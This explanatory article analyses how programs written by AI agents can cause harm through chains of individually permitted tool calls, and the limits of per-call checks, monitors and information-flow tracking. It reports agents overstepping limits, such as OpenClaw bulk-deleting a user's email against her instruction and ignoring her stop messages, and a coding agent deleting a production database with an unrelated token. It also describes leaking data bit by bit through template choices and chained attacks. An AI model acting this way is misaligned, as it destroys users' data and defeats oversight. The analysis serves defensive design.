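# Harmful combinations of individually safe tool calls in programs written by AI agents

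## What is a typed binding, and what changes when an agent writes a program over it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software functions, such as ones that look up a record, send a message or delete a file. The software around the model usually decides whether to allow each call by checking that call alone. Some agents now write short programs that make hundreds or thousands of calls in one run. A run is a harmful composition if it does harm even though every call in it passes its check. For example, a program can delete every record by calling a function that deletes one record in a loop, and a program allowed to read customer files and send email can email those files to a stranger.

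A language model produces only text, so it requests a function call by writing text. *Code Mode*, an article by Varda and Pai for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes the usual mechanism. Developers train the model to write a special marker, a short message in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) that names a function and its arguments, and a closing marker. In the article's example, a user asks about the weather in Austin, Texas, and the model writes a message that names a weather function with the city as its argument. The software that runs the model stops it at the closing marker, calls the weather service, and gives the model the answer (93 degrees Fahrenheit, sunny) as further input. Developers call such a function a tool and the request a tool call.

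A schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments a function accepts, which the model needs to call it correctly, and of the data it returns. *Strict tool use*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, uses the example of a booking function whose schema requires the number of passengers to be an integer. Claude might still write "two", and the function would fail. Anthropic's "strict" setting prevents this by restricting the model, at each step, to tokens (words or fragments of words) that keep the message valid under the schema.

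A binding offers the same function to a program. The host, the trusted software in charge, runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that normally has no internet access. The host gives the program a set of functions to call, whose bodies run outside the sandbox with the host's credentials. Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* builds a binding for saving notes from a description, a schema that requires a single string, and a function body that writes the note to storage. The program can call the function by name but can't access the storage directly. Varda and Pai point out that this is more secure than the older arrangement, in which code gets general network access and a secret key. With bindings, every call goes first to the host, which adds the key itself, so the code can't leak it.

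The binding is "typed" because it has a schema. Cloudflare's software turns the schemas into declarations in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with declared data types, and the model reads these before it writes any code. How much the type constrains a call varies a lot. According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference*, if a developer supplies no input schema for a function, the function gets one that accepts any fields. Carey's *Code Mode*, a second Cloudflare article under that name, describes a server that gives agents access to more than 2,500 operations in the company's own API through one general request function, which takes a method and a path.

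### A helpdesk with four functions

Take a company whose helpdesk holds 12,000 closed tickets. It gives an agent four bindings:

```ts
listTickets(status: "open" | "closed", cursor: string | null)
    // returns one page of tickets, and the cursor for the next page
getCustomer(id: string)
    // returns name, email, postal address, and whether this is a test account
deleteTicket(id: string)
sendEmail(to: string, subject: string, body: string)
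```

A team lead asks the agent to delete the closed tickets that staff created from test accounts, and to send her the number. The agent could do this by direct calling, one request at a time. It asks for the first page of tickets, reads it, asks for the customer behind the first ticket, reads that record, and decides whether to delete. It may issue several calls together, but it has to wait for their results before it can choose the next ones. In the terms of *ProgAgent* (2026), a paper on training models for this kind of work, the alternative is programmatic tool calling. The model writes the whole job down once:

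```js
let page = { next: null }, removed = 0;
do {
  page = await listTickets("closed", page.next);
  for (const t of page.tickets) {
    const owner = await getCustomer(t.customerId);
    if (owner.isTest) { await deleteTicket(t.id); removed++; }
  }
} while (page.next);
await sendEmail("lead@helpdesk.example", "Cleanup", `${removed} test tickets deleted`);
return removed;
```

Suppose a page holds 100 tickets and 300 of the 12,000 tickets come from test accounts. The program's ten lines then make 12,421 calls: 120 to `listTickets`, 12,000 to `getCustomer`, 300 to `deleteTicket` and one to `sendEmail`. The trace of the run is the ordered list of those calls, with their arguments and results. The model receives only the number 300.

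Developers want this because direct calling is slow and expensive at such sizes. Every result is added to the model's context, the text it takes as input at each step, and the developer pays for that text by the token. If a customer record takes 200 tokens, the records alone use 2.4 million tokens to produce one count. The model also has to run again between batches of calls, which takes time. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports that writing programs cut billed input tokens by about 38 percent, with no change in accuracy, on an internal benchmark of project-management tasks with 75 tools. But on a customer-service benchmark where the agent makes one or two calls per turn, Anthropic found that programs cost about 8 percent more.

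Models also get through long lists of calls more reliably when they write programs. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consulting firm PwC, tested models on making many independent calls in a single step. With ordinary JSON calls, Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop some at around 70, but it issued all 100 when it wrote a program. The functions were stand-ins that contacted no real service, and the study located the threshold for only this one model, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, dropped calls accidentally limit how much a model can delete in one step, and a loop removes that limit.

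When an agent writes a program over typed bindings, the model can't use its judgment between calls. In the helpdesk program, the model chooses the deletion rule, `owner.isTest`, before it sees any customer records, and it can't notice odd records while the program runs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends such programs for bounded work that needs no fresh judgment between steps, and prefers direct calls where each result may change the model's next decision.

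### Where the program runs, and which calls come out

Three companies currently document products of this kind. They differ mainly in who runs the sandbox.

In Cloudflare's version, Code Mode, the model receives a single tool that accepts code. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, the code runs in an isolated Worker, a small JavaScript environment started afresh for each pass, with outgoing connections blocked unless the developer opens them. A runtime in the developer's own application intercepts each binding call before the underlying function runs. It gives the call a sequence number and logs its arguments, state and, by default, result. When the program ends, the model gets the program's return value and console output. If a function requires a person's approval, the run pauses and the model gets a notice of the pending call instead. The developer can also shorten the return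 value before the model receives it, and the log then keeps the original if it fits.

OpenAI runs the program itself. According to OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, each program is JavaScript that runs in a new, isolated copy of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with no direct network access, no general file system, and no memory of earlier programs. When the program calls one of the developer's functions, it pauses, and OpenAI's response to the developer's application includes the program's source code, the function's name and arguments, and a "caller" field that identifies the program. The application runs the function and sends back the result with the caller field unchanged, and the program resumes. When the program ends, a separate item delivers its result to the model. A program may also use tools that OpenAI hosts, such as its code interpreter, and OpenAI runs those without the developer's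 application. The feature arrived with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists it for the newer models too.

Anthropic's product follows a similar pattern in Python. The program runs in a container hosted by Anthropic and pauses at each call to one of the developer's tools. The developer's application receives the call, again with a caller field, and returns the result as text, which goes to the program. Only the program's printed output and any error messages enter Claude's context. Unlike OpenAI's runtime, the container can outlive the program. Anthropic keeps containers for up to 30 days, and a developer can reuse one with its state intact by sending its identifier with the next request.

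The host runs the sandbox and answers the calls. In Cloudflare's design, the developer's application does both. With OpenAI and Anthropic, the model's vendor runs the sandbox, and the developer answers the calls with its own credentials. Whichever product the helpdesk company picks, its own software is therefore the last to handle a `deleteTicket` call before the ticket is deleted.

### Why the host has to check the arguments itself

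Anthropic states that programmatic calling does not support tools with the strict setting. It gives no reason, but the way the setting works suggests one. Strict mode constrains the tokens that the model writes. In a direct call those tokens are the arguments, so strict mode can guarantee their types. In the helpdesk program the model writes `deleteTicket(t.id)`, and `t.id` has no value until the program runs and `listTickets` returns, so constraining the model's tokens cannot guarantee the type of that value.

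The host therefore has to check, before acting on a call, that the required fields are present, that each has the right type, and that the values fall within the allowed range. A developer who moves a tool from direct calls into programs loses the guarantee that arguments are well formed, possibly without noticing. OpenAI tells developers to check arguments and permissions on every call, including calls from programs running on OpenAI's servers. In Cloudflare's package, validation depends on which part a developer imports. The function that prepares tools in the main package does not validate inputs against their schemas, while the variant for the AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, does so where a schema is available. The model's code looks the same in both cases.

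A test of this sort is a per-call check. It sees one call and its arguments, and nothing of the calls before it.

### Who sees what

The host sees every call to a function it owns. In the helpdesk run, that is the full trace of 12,421 entries, though a developer on OpenAI's or Anthropic's service receives it in pieces as the program pauses and resumes. The caller field lets the application group the calls that came from one program. An application that ignores the field still receives every call, but as thousands of separate requests with no sign that they belong together. The host can also read the program's source code, which Cloudflare stores in its log and OpenAI and Anthropic include in their responses.

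The model sees only the program it wrote and the final output. It can give the team lead the number 300, but it cannot tell them which tickets were deleted, or whether one of them belonged to a real customer with a wrongly set flag, because the program did not return that information. The model could have written a program that returns all the deleted tickets, or every record it read. It chooses what to return before the run, and the token savings come from returning little.

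Between calls, the program takes a customer number out of a ticket, tests a flag, and adds one to a counter, all inside the sandbox. The host receives a request for a certain customer and then a request to delete a certain ticket, but not the condition that connects them. In this program the link is easy to guess. It would be harder to guess if the program loaded all 12,000 records, sorted and merged them, and only then started deleting, because the trace would show a long run of reads followed by a long run of deletions.

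A host can recover the missing part if it keeps the source code and every result, because rerunning the code with those results repeats the computation. Cloudflare's runtime does this to resume a run that paused for approval. It starts the program from the top and, for each call that already took effect, returns the logged result instead of executing the call again. The calls must come in the same order with the same arguments, and a program that reads the clock or a random number generator may take a different path the second time. Cloudflare provides a function that records such values once, but the model has to include it in the program. The log can also be incomplete, because developers can exempt reads with large results from storage, and by default the runtime keeps only the 50 most recent finished runs.

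On OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, the developer has to build the log. Anthropic's debugging tips include logging all calls and results. Cloudflare's replay is designed to let an interrupted program finish. To find out why a program chose a particular ticket, the host has to write its own analysis, and it has to run that analysis while the program waits if the answer is needed before the deletion.

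## What does a check on each call bound, and what does it leave open?

A per-call check already rules out many calls at the helpdesk. Suppose the host adds some conditions to the four schemas. A ticket number must be "T-" followed by digits. An email must go to a single address, and its body can have at most 5,000 characters. No call may delete a ticket that the legal department has marked for retention, or write to the all-staff mailing list. A program that calls `deleteAllTickets()` fails because the sandbox has no binding with that name. `deleteTicket("*")` fails because the star doesn't match the pattern, and a call that passes a list of ticket numbers fails because the schema requires one string. A call to delete a retained ticket fails even though its form is correct.

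These refusals don't depend on the model, so they hold even if it misunderstands the request or follows a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data the agent reads, such as the text of a ticket, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. One call can still delete at most one ticket, and one email can carry at most 5,000 characters to one address. But the checks don't limit how many calls a program can make.

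### Permission without memory

Let P be the set of calls that a check permits. Each member of P is a function with particular arguments, so `deleteTicket("T-1")` and `deleteTicket("T-2")` are different members. A trace passes if every call in it belongs to P, so the passing traces are all the finite sequences of calls from P, written `P*`. A passing trace still passes if the program repeats it 1,000 times or shuffles its calls. Running one passing trace after another also gives a passing trace.

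A per-call check therefore prevents a harm only if every way of doing that harm includes some call outside P. A developer can always arrange this by making P smaller, but then the agent loses the removed calls for every purpose. Let U be the set of calls that occur in at least one run the company wants. P has to contain U, or some wanted run fails. So a check that permits every wanted run can stop a harmful trace only if that trace contains a call outside U.

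Mass deletion at the helpdesk involves no such call. For each ticket from T-1 to T-12000, staff may someday have a good reason to delete it. Each deletion therefore belongs to U, so P contains them all, and the check passes a trace that deletes all 12,000 tickets in one run. Leaks can pass in the same way. Staff sometimes need the agent to email a customer's address to a courier, so the check has to permit that email, and it will also permit it when nobody has asked for a delivery.

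*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) models a monitor as an automaton whose state holds whatever the monitor has kept from past calls. The automaton changes state as calls arrive and refuses any call for which its current state has no transition. A per-call check is an automaton with a single state, which Fong calls memoryless. He proves that if one monitor can tell apart every pair of past traces that another can, and some others, then it can enforce every policy the other can, and some others. A memoryless monitor treats all past traces alike, so any monitor that distinguishes some of them can enforce all the same policies and more.

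Many real checks look something up. Looking up the retention mark causes no problem, because none of the four bindings can change it. But suppose the check refuses any deletion once fewer than 11,000 tickets remain. It still handles one call at a time, but the size of the ticket table depends on earlier deletions, so the database serves as a memory of them. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) let a check depend on the current state of the system. They still find runs that pass every check but break the user's overall policy.

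Agents do carry out such runs. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 483 attacks built from chains of calls whose early steps look harmless, and the attacks succeeded 91.2 percent of the time on average.

### Quantity, combined knowledge and provenance

What would the host have to record in order to refuse the harmful runs and allow the wanted ones? That depends on the harm.

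A limit on the number of calls is enough to prevent mass deletion. The cleanup needs about 300 deletions, and the harmful run makes 12,000 of the same kind. A host that counts `deleteTicket` calls and refuses the 501st would allow the cleanup and stop the harmful run after 500 deletions.

Pandey and colleagues tested a guard that tracks the total amount disclosed, using a live agent on a calendar task in which the user had consented to limited disclosure. Without a guard, Qwen3-30B disclosed too much in 22 of 60 runs, although each call passed its own test. With a guard that compared each call with the declared purpose, it still disclosed too much in 20 of 60, which is no measurable improvement. With the guard that tracked the total, it never did, and that guard blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Pandey and colleagues designed both the task and the guard, so this result mainly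 confirms that the total was the right thing to record. Another model, Gemma-4, never disclosed too much even without a guard.

A total can't detect harm that comes from which records a program reads together. Suppose the helpdesk serves two rival insurers, and a run may read either one's customer records but not both. Fong discusses the commercial version of this rule, the Chinese Wall policy, which bars a consultant who has seen one company's files from seeing a competitor's. His monitor stores only the set of objects that each person has already accessed. The helpdesk's host could keep such a set for each run, and refuse a `getCustomer` call for one insurer once the set contains a customer of the other.

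A set of past calls, unlike a counter, doesn't record how many times a call was made. If a program sends the same email 5,000 times, the set stops growing after the first one. The set also doesn't record the order of calls. Fong gives the example of a policy that allows four calls, a, b, c and d, only in the orders abcd and badc. After two calls the set is {a, b} in both cases, so a monitor that keeps only the set can't tell whether c or d should come next. If it allows both permitted orders, it also allows abdc.

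To detect a leak, the host needs to know the provenance of the data a program sends, meaning the earlier results it came from, and even a complete list of calls doesn't provide this. The cleanup program ends by emailing the team lead "300 test tickets deleted", where 300 is the value of its counter. A second program could do the same work but fill in the house number of the last customer it read, which happens to be 300. The two traces would have identical calls, arguments and results, although the number comes from counting deletions in one and from a private record in the other. Searching each outgoing email for text from earlier results would catch a program that copies an address unaltered, but not one that writes the address backwards.

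Several papers describe this gap. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) criticizes guards whose context is a linear trace, because some policies depend on which event caused which, and proposes a graph of events instead. *ChainCaps* (2026) calls it "permission laundering" when a restricted value is transformed, mixed or rewritten on its way to a place it should not reach. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), the policy allows a database query and a GitHub project update individually but denies them in that order, because database records would flow to an external service. All three papers propose systems that track or label data, but whether such tracking works for agent-written programs is a separate question.

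### What a monitor with memory can enforce

A counter, a set of reads and a full history each record only a single run. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out the limit on what any mechanism can enforce by watching the steps of one execution and stopping the program when it is about to break the policy.

Such a mechanism has to judge each execution on its own, since it observes no others. It has to treat a bad beginning as bad whatever might follow, because the program could stop at any moment. And it can only act on violations that show up after a finite number of steps. Schneider observes that policies which meet these conditions are safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and any run that violates it has done so by a definite point. Schneider proves that no mechanism of this kind can enforce a policy that isn't a safety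 property.

"No run deletes more than 500 tickets" is a safety property, because a run violates it at a definite point, the 501st deletion. "Every cleanup ends with a report to the team lead" is not a safety property, because an unfinished run can always still send the report. A monitor can block the 501st deletion, but it can't make the program send the report.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. His automaton has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it doesn't allow a send in the second. Under the same rule, the helpdesk host would allow `sendEmail` until the first `getCustomer` call and refuse it from then on. A per-call check cannot enforce this rule, because if it permits both reads and emails, it permits them in either order. One extra state is therefore enough to enforce a rule that no per-call check can. But this rule is crude.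 The host would also refuse the cleanup program's report to the team lead, because the program reads 12,000 customer records before sending it. Finer rules about sequences of calls need a language to write them in, and several exist.

Schneider's monitors also depend on two practical conditions. One is that the monitor receives every relevant step. He warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and others hidden, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. If the helpdesk's software emails customers whenever their tickets are deleted, then `deleteTicket` sends email too. A monitor in the developer's application would also miss calls to the tools that OpenAI hosts.

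The other condition is that the monitor can prevent the step. Schneider gives the example of a policy that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it, because no monitor can stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refine his theory by separating the actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe.

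### Why a single run cannot show a leak

Schneider's theorem rules out exact enforcement of an important policy here, that private data must not influence what an outsider receives. This is because information flow depends on several possible runs of the program.

Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Information Flow*, written for a course at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a game to show that one run of a program may not reveal whether information flows from one variable to another. Two variables, x and y, can each be 0 or 1, and y starts at 0. One program leaves x alone and sets y to the opposite of x. The other sets x to 0 and y to 1, whatever x was before. One player picks a starting value for x, and the other secretly picks a program, runs it and shows the run. If x starts at 0, both programs produce the same run, in which x stays 0 and y becomes 1. Information flows from x to y only in the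 first program, but the player who sees the run can't tell which program produced it. Seeing a run from each starting value of x would settle it.

Noninterference, the standard policy against leaks, requires that what people with high clearance do has no effect on what people with low clearance observe. Whether a run is acceptable therefore depends on which other runs the system could have produced. In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider use the title term for conditions on the whole set of possible runs. They contrast these with rules that a single run can break, such as "no network write after a file read".

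Because of this difference, a check that refuses more runs can never break a safety property, but it can create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a check removes some of its runs so that it always outputs the secret bit, the system leaks the secret. Similarly, when the helpdesk's retention rule makes the host refuse to delete T-88, the program can infer that the legal department has an interest in T-88.

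A helpdesk program could leak information in the way Fredrikson's game describes. It reads one customer's record and, if the address is in Leeds, emails "All quiet" to an outsider. The email contains nothing from the record, yet the outsider learns that the customer lives in Leeds. A program that always sends "All quiet" would leave the same trace for a customer in Leeds.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor for agents detects none of these violations if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. A violation consists of two runs that should have disclosed the same thing but didn't. Each run complies when taken alone, so flagging it would be a false alarm.

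They then tested this with nine language models as judges. In the scenario, an assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It offers slot 10 if a busy block is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if the block is a confidential interview. When the models judged the assistant's steps one by one, eight of them approved every step in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked at least one step in 3. When they saw the meeting run and the interview run together, eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The scenarios are small and synthetic, so the proof is stronger evidence than the trials, but the trials suggest that the judges lacked information rather than skill. These results don't show that agents often leak in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not do so in 80 test episodes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7 percent.

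The host of an agent-written program can do more than a pure monitor because it can have the source code. Schneider's theorem explicitly excludes mechanisms that analyze a program's text or have information about its alternative executions. So a host could rerun the program in a sandbox with stand-ins for the real functions, answer its reads from the log with one customer's record altered, and compare the emails that the two runs would send. Fredrikson describes a related method that yields proofs. It joins a program to a copy of itself with renamed variables, so that one run of the combined program contains two runs of the original, and noninterference becomes a safety property of the combined program. However, reruns test only the alterations that the host tries, and they miss the case where the model read the record earlier and then wrote the address into the program as a constant.

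Most systems use an approximation that can be checked on a single run. In taint tracking, the monitor marks data from a sensitive source, marks every value the program computes from it, and stops the program if a marked value is about to reach a forbidden destination. The monitor therefore checks a safety property of one run instead of comparing many. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) shows that such tracking can enforce safety properties and "explicit secrecy", which concerns data that moves by direct computation. The tracking doesn't cover information that moves through a program's choice of branch, as in the Leeds email.

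Fredrikson discusses the obvious repair, marking everything the program does after it branches on sensitive data. This catches the missing flows, but it also marks values that don't depend on the data, as when both branches assign the same number. Pandey and colleagues point out that this would block nearly every disclosure after an agent has read something private.

The cleanup program shows both errors. It adds one to its counter inside the branch `if (owner.isTest)` and never copies data from a customer record into the counter. Basic tracking therefore leaves the total of 300 unmarked, and the host would let the program send it to anyone. If the host also tracks branches, the counter carries the marks of all 12,000 customer records, so the host would refuse to send the total to an outside contractor, even though it reveals almost nothing about any one customer.

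### Would narrower types be enough?

A developer can sometimes avoid the need for this memory by choosing narrower types for the helpdesk's functions. If the agent only ever does cleanups, the developer can replace `sendEmail` with `reportCount(n: integer)` and have the host fill in the team lead's address and the wording. P then contains no call that emails a stranger, so no trace can email one. The host can also look up the owner of a ticket before each deletion and refuse unless it is a test account, so no sequence of calls can delete a real customer's ticket. Both harms now require a call that the host can refuse without knowing about earlier calls, so the per-call check is enough.

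The developer can go further by choosing a new P for each task. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of calls solves it whatever the data is. "Delete tickets T-88 and T-91" is such a task, and for that run the host can permit exactly those two deletions. The cleanup is data dependent, because which tickets to delete depends on what the records contain. The host could find those tickets itself by checking every ticket's owner, but then a developer would have written the condition that the agent was supposed to write.

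Narrow types are also a strong defense against hidden instructions in incoming data. In the system that Costa and colleagues built, a separate model without tools reads untrusted text and can only answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer has no room for a hidden instruction. But an outgoing yes or no still carries one bit, and a program can send any number of bits by repeating the call in a loop.

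Suppose the helpdesk also wants the agent to write to customers. The developer replaces `sendEmail` with `notifyCustomer(id, template)`, where the template is a number from 1 to 8 and the host holds the eight texts. The program can no longer send free text, but it can choose the template according to what it has read, so each call can carry three bits. A 40-character address, at eight bits per character, is 320 bits, so a program could send it in 107 notices to an account that an outsider controls, compared with one call to `sendEmail`.

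So the narrower type slows the leak a hundredfold, and the problem becomes how many notices a program sends rather than what an email contains. The host can address that only by counting notices. If it allows three per account in a run, one account can receive about nine bits, or roughly one letter of the address.

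## How does a delete of one item become a mass deletion?

Suppose the helpdesk company is closing down its old archive and wants every closed ticket gone. The agent could do this with five lines:

```js
let page = { next: null };
do {
  page = await listTickets("closed", page.next);
  for (const t of page.tickets) await deleteTicket(t.id);
} while (page.next);
```

The first call passes null as the cursor, and the host returns the first 100 closed tickets with a cursor for the next page. The inner loop calls `deleteTicket` 100 times. The program then fetches the next page and repeats the process until the host returns no cursor. If the legal department has marked no tickets for retention, the program deletes all 12,000 tickets after 120 pages. The host receives each deletion as a call with one well-formed ticket number.

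This program is correct if the company is closing its archive, but disastrous if the team lead wanted to delete only the 300 tickets from test accounts. The trace is the same in both cases, so the host can't determine from the calls which request it is carrying out. Ordinary programming mistakes can produce the wrong program without any attack on the helpdesk.

### Faults in the loop

The model might assume that `listTickets` can filter by account type, as many such functions can, and leave out the customer lookup:

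```js
page = await listTickets("closed", page.next, { account: "test" });
```

The function takes only two arguments, but JavaScript lets a caller pass more. Unless the sandbox or the host rejects the third argument, the function ignores it and returns every closed ticket. The program then deletes them all because it contains no other test.

A filter can also be empty. Another program might collect the IDs of all test accounts in a list called `ids`, then delete each ticket for which `ids.length === 0 || ids.includes(t.customerId)`. Search forms often use this kind of condition because an empty search box means no restriction. If a developer has renamed the `isTest` field, the program finds no test accounts, the list stays empty, and the program deletes every ticket.

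The condition can also be reversed. Programmers often write conditions that skip items, such as `if (owner.isTest) continue;`. That line is correct in a program that emails customers but not test accounts. In the cleanup, it keeps the 300 test tickets and deletes the 11,700 real ones. The program then emails the team lead "11700 test tickets deleted".

A cursor can run past the intended range. Say the lead asks the agent to delete the oldest tickets, up to T-500, and the host lists tickets oldest first. The program is written to stop when it reaches T-500, but if somebody deleted T-500 last year, it keeps deleting to the end of the list. The cursor can also wrap around, because null means "start at the first page" when passed to the helpdesk's functions and "no more pages" when they return it. A program that should delete the newest 2,000 tickets might start at page 101 and fetch 30 pages,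 although only 20 remain. After page 120 it passes null, gets page 1, and deletes the 1,000 oldest tickets too.

An error handler can widen the set. Suppose the developer notices the ignored filter and makes the host reject unknown arguments. The model might then write:

```js
try { page = await listTickets("closed", cursor, { account: "test" }); }
catch { page = await listTickets("closed", cursor); }
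```

The first call now fails, but the second is valid and returns every closed ticket, so the stricter check hasn't helped. A handler like this makes sense in a program that only displays tickets, where a list that is too long is better than none.

Agents can behave similarly outside programs, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article for the hosting company Railway. He says that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse by trying to fix the mistake. He gives no figures for how often this happens.

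A host that looks up each ticket's owner before deleting it can stop the faulty programs that were meant to delete only test tickets. The lookup doesn't help with the cursor that runs past T-500, because that limit comes from one request, and the host can enforce it only if someone passes it on in a form the host can check.

### Ten minutes

At 20 calls a second, 12,000 deletions take 600 seconds, or ten minutes. The 120 calls that list the pages add six seconds. If someone notices after three minutes, the program has already deleted about 3,600 tickets.

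This assumes that the program waits for each deletion to finish before it starts the next, but a program can also start all 100 deletions on a page at once. If the host can keep up and each call still takes a twentieth of a second, the program deletes everything on a page in a tenth of a second and the whole archive in 12 seconds. An agent that calls functions directly, making one deletion per three-second step, would need ten hours.

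### Why harm can grow faster than the count

Tickets often hold overlapping information, so the harm of deleting 12,000 of them often depends on which ones are deleted together. If each ticket mattered only by itself, the harm would be about 12,000 times that of deleting one.

Suppose the 12,000 tickets are 6,000 cases with two copies of each, and a faulty loop deletes tickets at random. A case is lost only when both copies are deleted. After 120 deletions, one percent of the tickets, each case has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being lost, so the expected number of lost cases is 0.6. That number rises to 60 after 1,200 deletions and to all 6,000 after 12,000. Ten times as many deletions destroy a hundred times as many cases, or a thousand times as many if each case has three copies.

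Repair takes longer too. If staff can rebuild 20 tickets a day from old emails and invoices, 300 tickets take 15 working days, and a customer waits about 7.5 working days on average. Rebuilding 12,000 tickets takes 600 working days, with an average wait of 300. Because there are 40 times as many tickets and the average wait is 40 times as long, the total waiting time is 1,600 times as great.

A program can also destroy every copy without any randomness, by following a rule that looks sensible for each ticket. Suppose a nightly job saves backups of some closed tickets in the same table, and each backup has a `copyOf` field with the number of its original. Of the 12,000 closed tickets, 5,000 are originals with a backup, 5,000 are the backups, and 2,000 have no copy. The team lead asks the agent to remove duplicates. The program loads all the closed tickets into a list called `all`, and continues:

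```js
const ids = new Set(all.map(t => t.id));
const copied = new Set(all.map(t => t.copyOf));
const originals = all.filter(t => copied.has(t.id));  // a backup exists
const backups = all.filter(t => ids.has(t.copyOf));   // an original exists
for (const t of [...originals, ...backups]) await deleteTicket(t.id);
```

For example, ticket T-7 has a backup, T-9007. The program puts T-7 on the list of originals because T-9007 exists, and it puts T-9007 on the list of backups because T-7 exists. Both tickets exist when the program makes the lists, so deleting either one alone would lose nothing. But the program deletes both, along with the other 4,999 pairs, leaving only the 2,000 tickets that never had a backup.

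The program's mistake is to test every ticket before deleting any. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, because a condition that held when the program tested it no longer holds when the program acts on it. If the program tested each ticket again just before deleting it, it would delete T-7, find that T-9007 no longer has an original, and keep T-9007.

The host could run the same test before each deletion. This per-call check reads the ticket table, so earlier deletions affect its result. It would allow the deletion of the 5,000 originals and refuse that of the 5,000 backups. However, if the program sends the deletions of T-7 and T-9007 at the same time, the host might look up both tickets before deleting either, and allow both. The host therefore has to do the lookup and the deletion as one indivisible step.

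A broader function, such as a `deleteTickets(ids)` that deletes a whole list, could make this harm easier to catch. If a program passed all 10,000 numbers in one call, the host would receive every pair at once and could refuse any list that contains a ticket together with its only copy. The host would still need to consult the table, because a program can split the list over several calls.

### Summer Yue's inbox

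In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw bulk-deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The agent ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat from her phone. In a post copied by Willison (2026), she says she had asked it to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to".

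Her screenshot shows the agent running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. One command searched the inbox with a limit of 20 results. Another included a comment with a plan to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except for emails on a list to keep, and a third included "Keep looping until we clear everything old". A list of emails to keep is risky in a loop because any email missing from it goes in the trash. With a list of emails to delete, a missing entry would only have left an email in place.

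The number of emails deleted is uncertain. The agent wrote in the chat afterwards that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. TechBriefly (2026) puts the number at more than 200. Ahmed's (2026) *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told a technology conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, though the agent did not claim this. Gmail normally keeps trashed emails for 30 days, so Yue may have permanently lost fewer.

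Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing and then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept running commands until she ran to the computer and killed the agent's processes. Another user told her that OpenClaw aborts its work when it receives the single word "stop". PC Gamer (2026) points out that her screenshots never show that word on its own, and questions whether the episode was real.

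A change to the software supports the user's explanation. Version 2026.2.24, released shortly after her post, added "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase still has to be the whole message, and "Stop don't do anything" isn't among the examples in the release notes. So OpenClaw already had a stop switch outside the model, but it probably compared each message with a fixed list that didn't include hers. If so, the software treated her messages as ordinary chat, which doesn't by itself interrupt a running command.

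Yue attributed the deletions to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that this lost her original instruction. The same workflow had succeeded for weeks on a small test inbox, and she called relying on that a "rookie mistake". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that her instruction was vulnerable to compaction because she had given it in the chat. Text in the agent's memory file survives compaction.

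Her explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it from the agent's logs. When she later asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict her account, but her question had just repeated the instruction, so the model could have answered that way with no memory of it. Yue also considered another cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but told a questioner on X that she might have missed something.

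The agent used command-line tools with access to Yue's account, not typed bindings, so no host checked its deletions against a schema. Her case is evidence of what iteration and speed can do, not of a failure of schemas. A schema alone probably wouldn't have saved the emails, because the agent's purpose was to clear out old email and a function `trashEmail(id)` would have accepted them one by one. The instruction to wait failed, and it existed only as text for the model. A host can hold deletions until a person approves them, whatever the model's context contains.

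### One call that was too powerful

On 24 April 2026, a single call deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the separate environment where developers test changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. The agent used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation.

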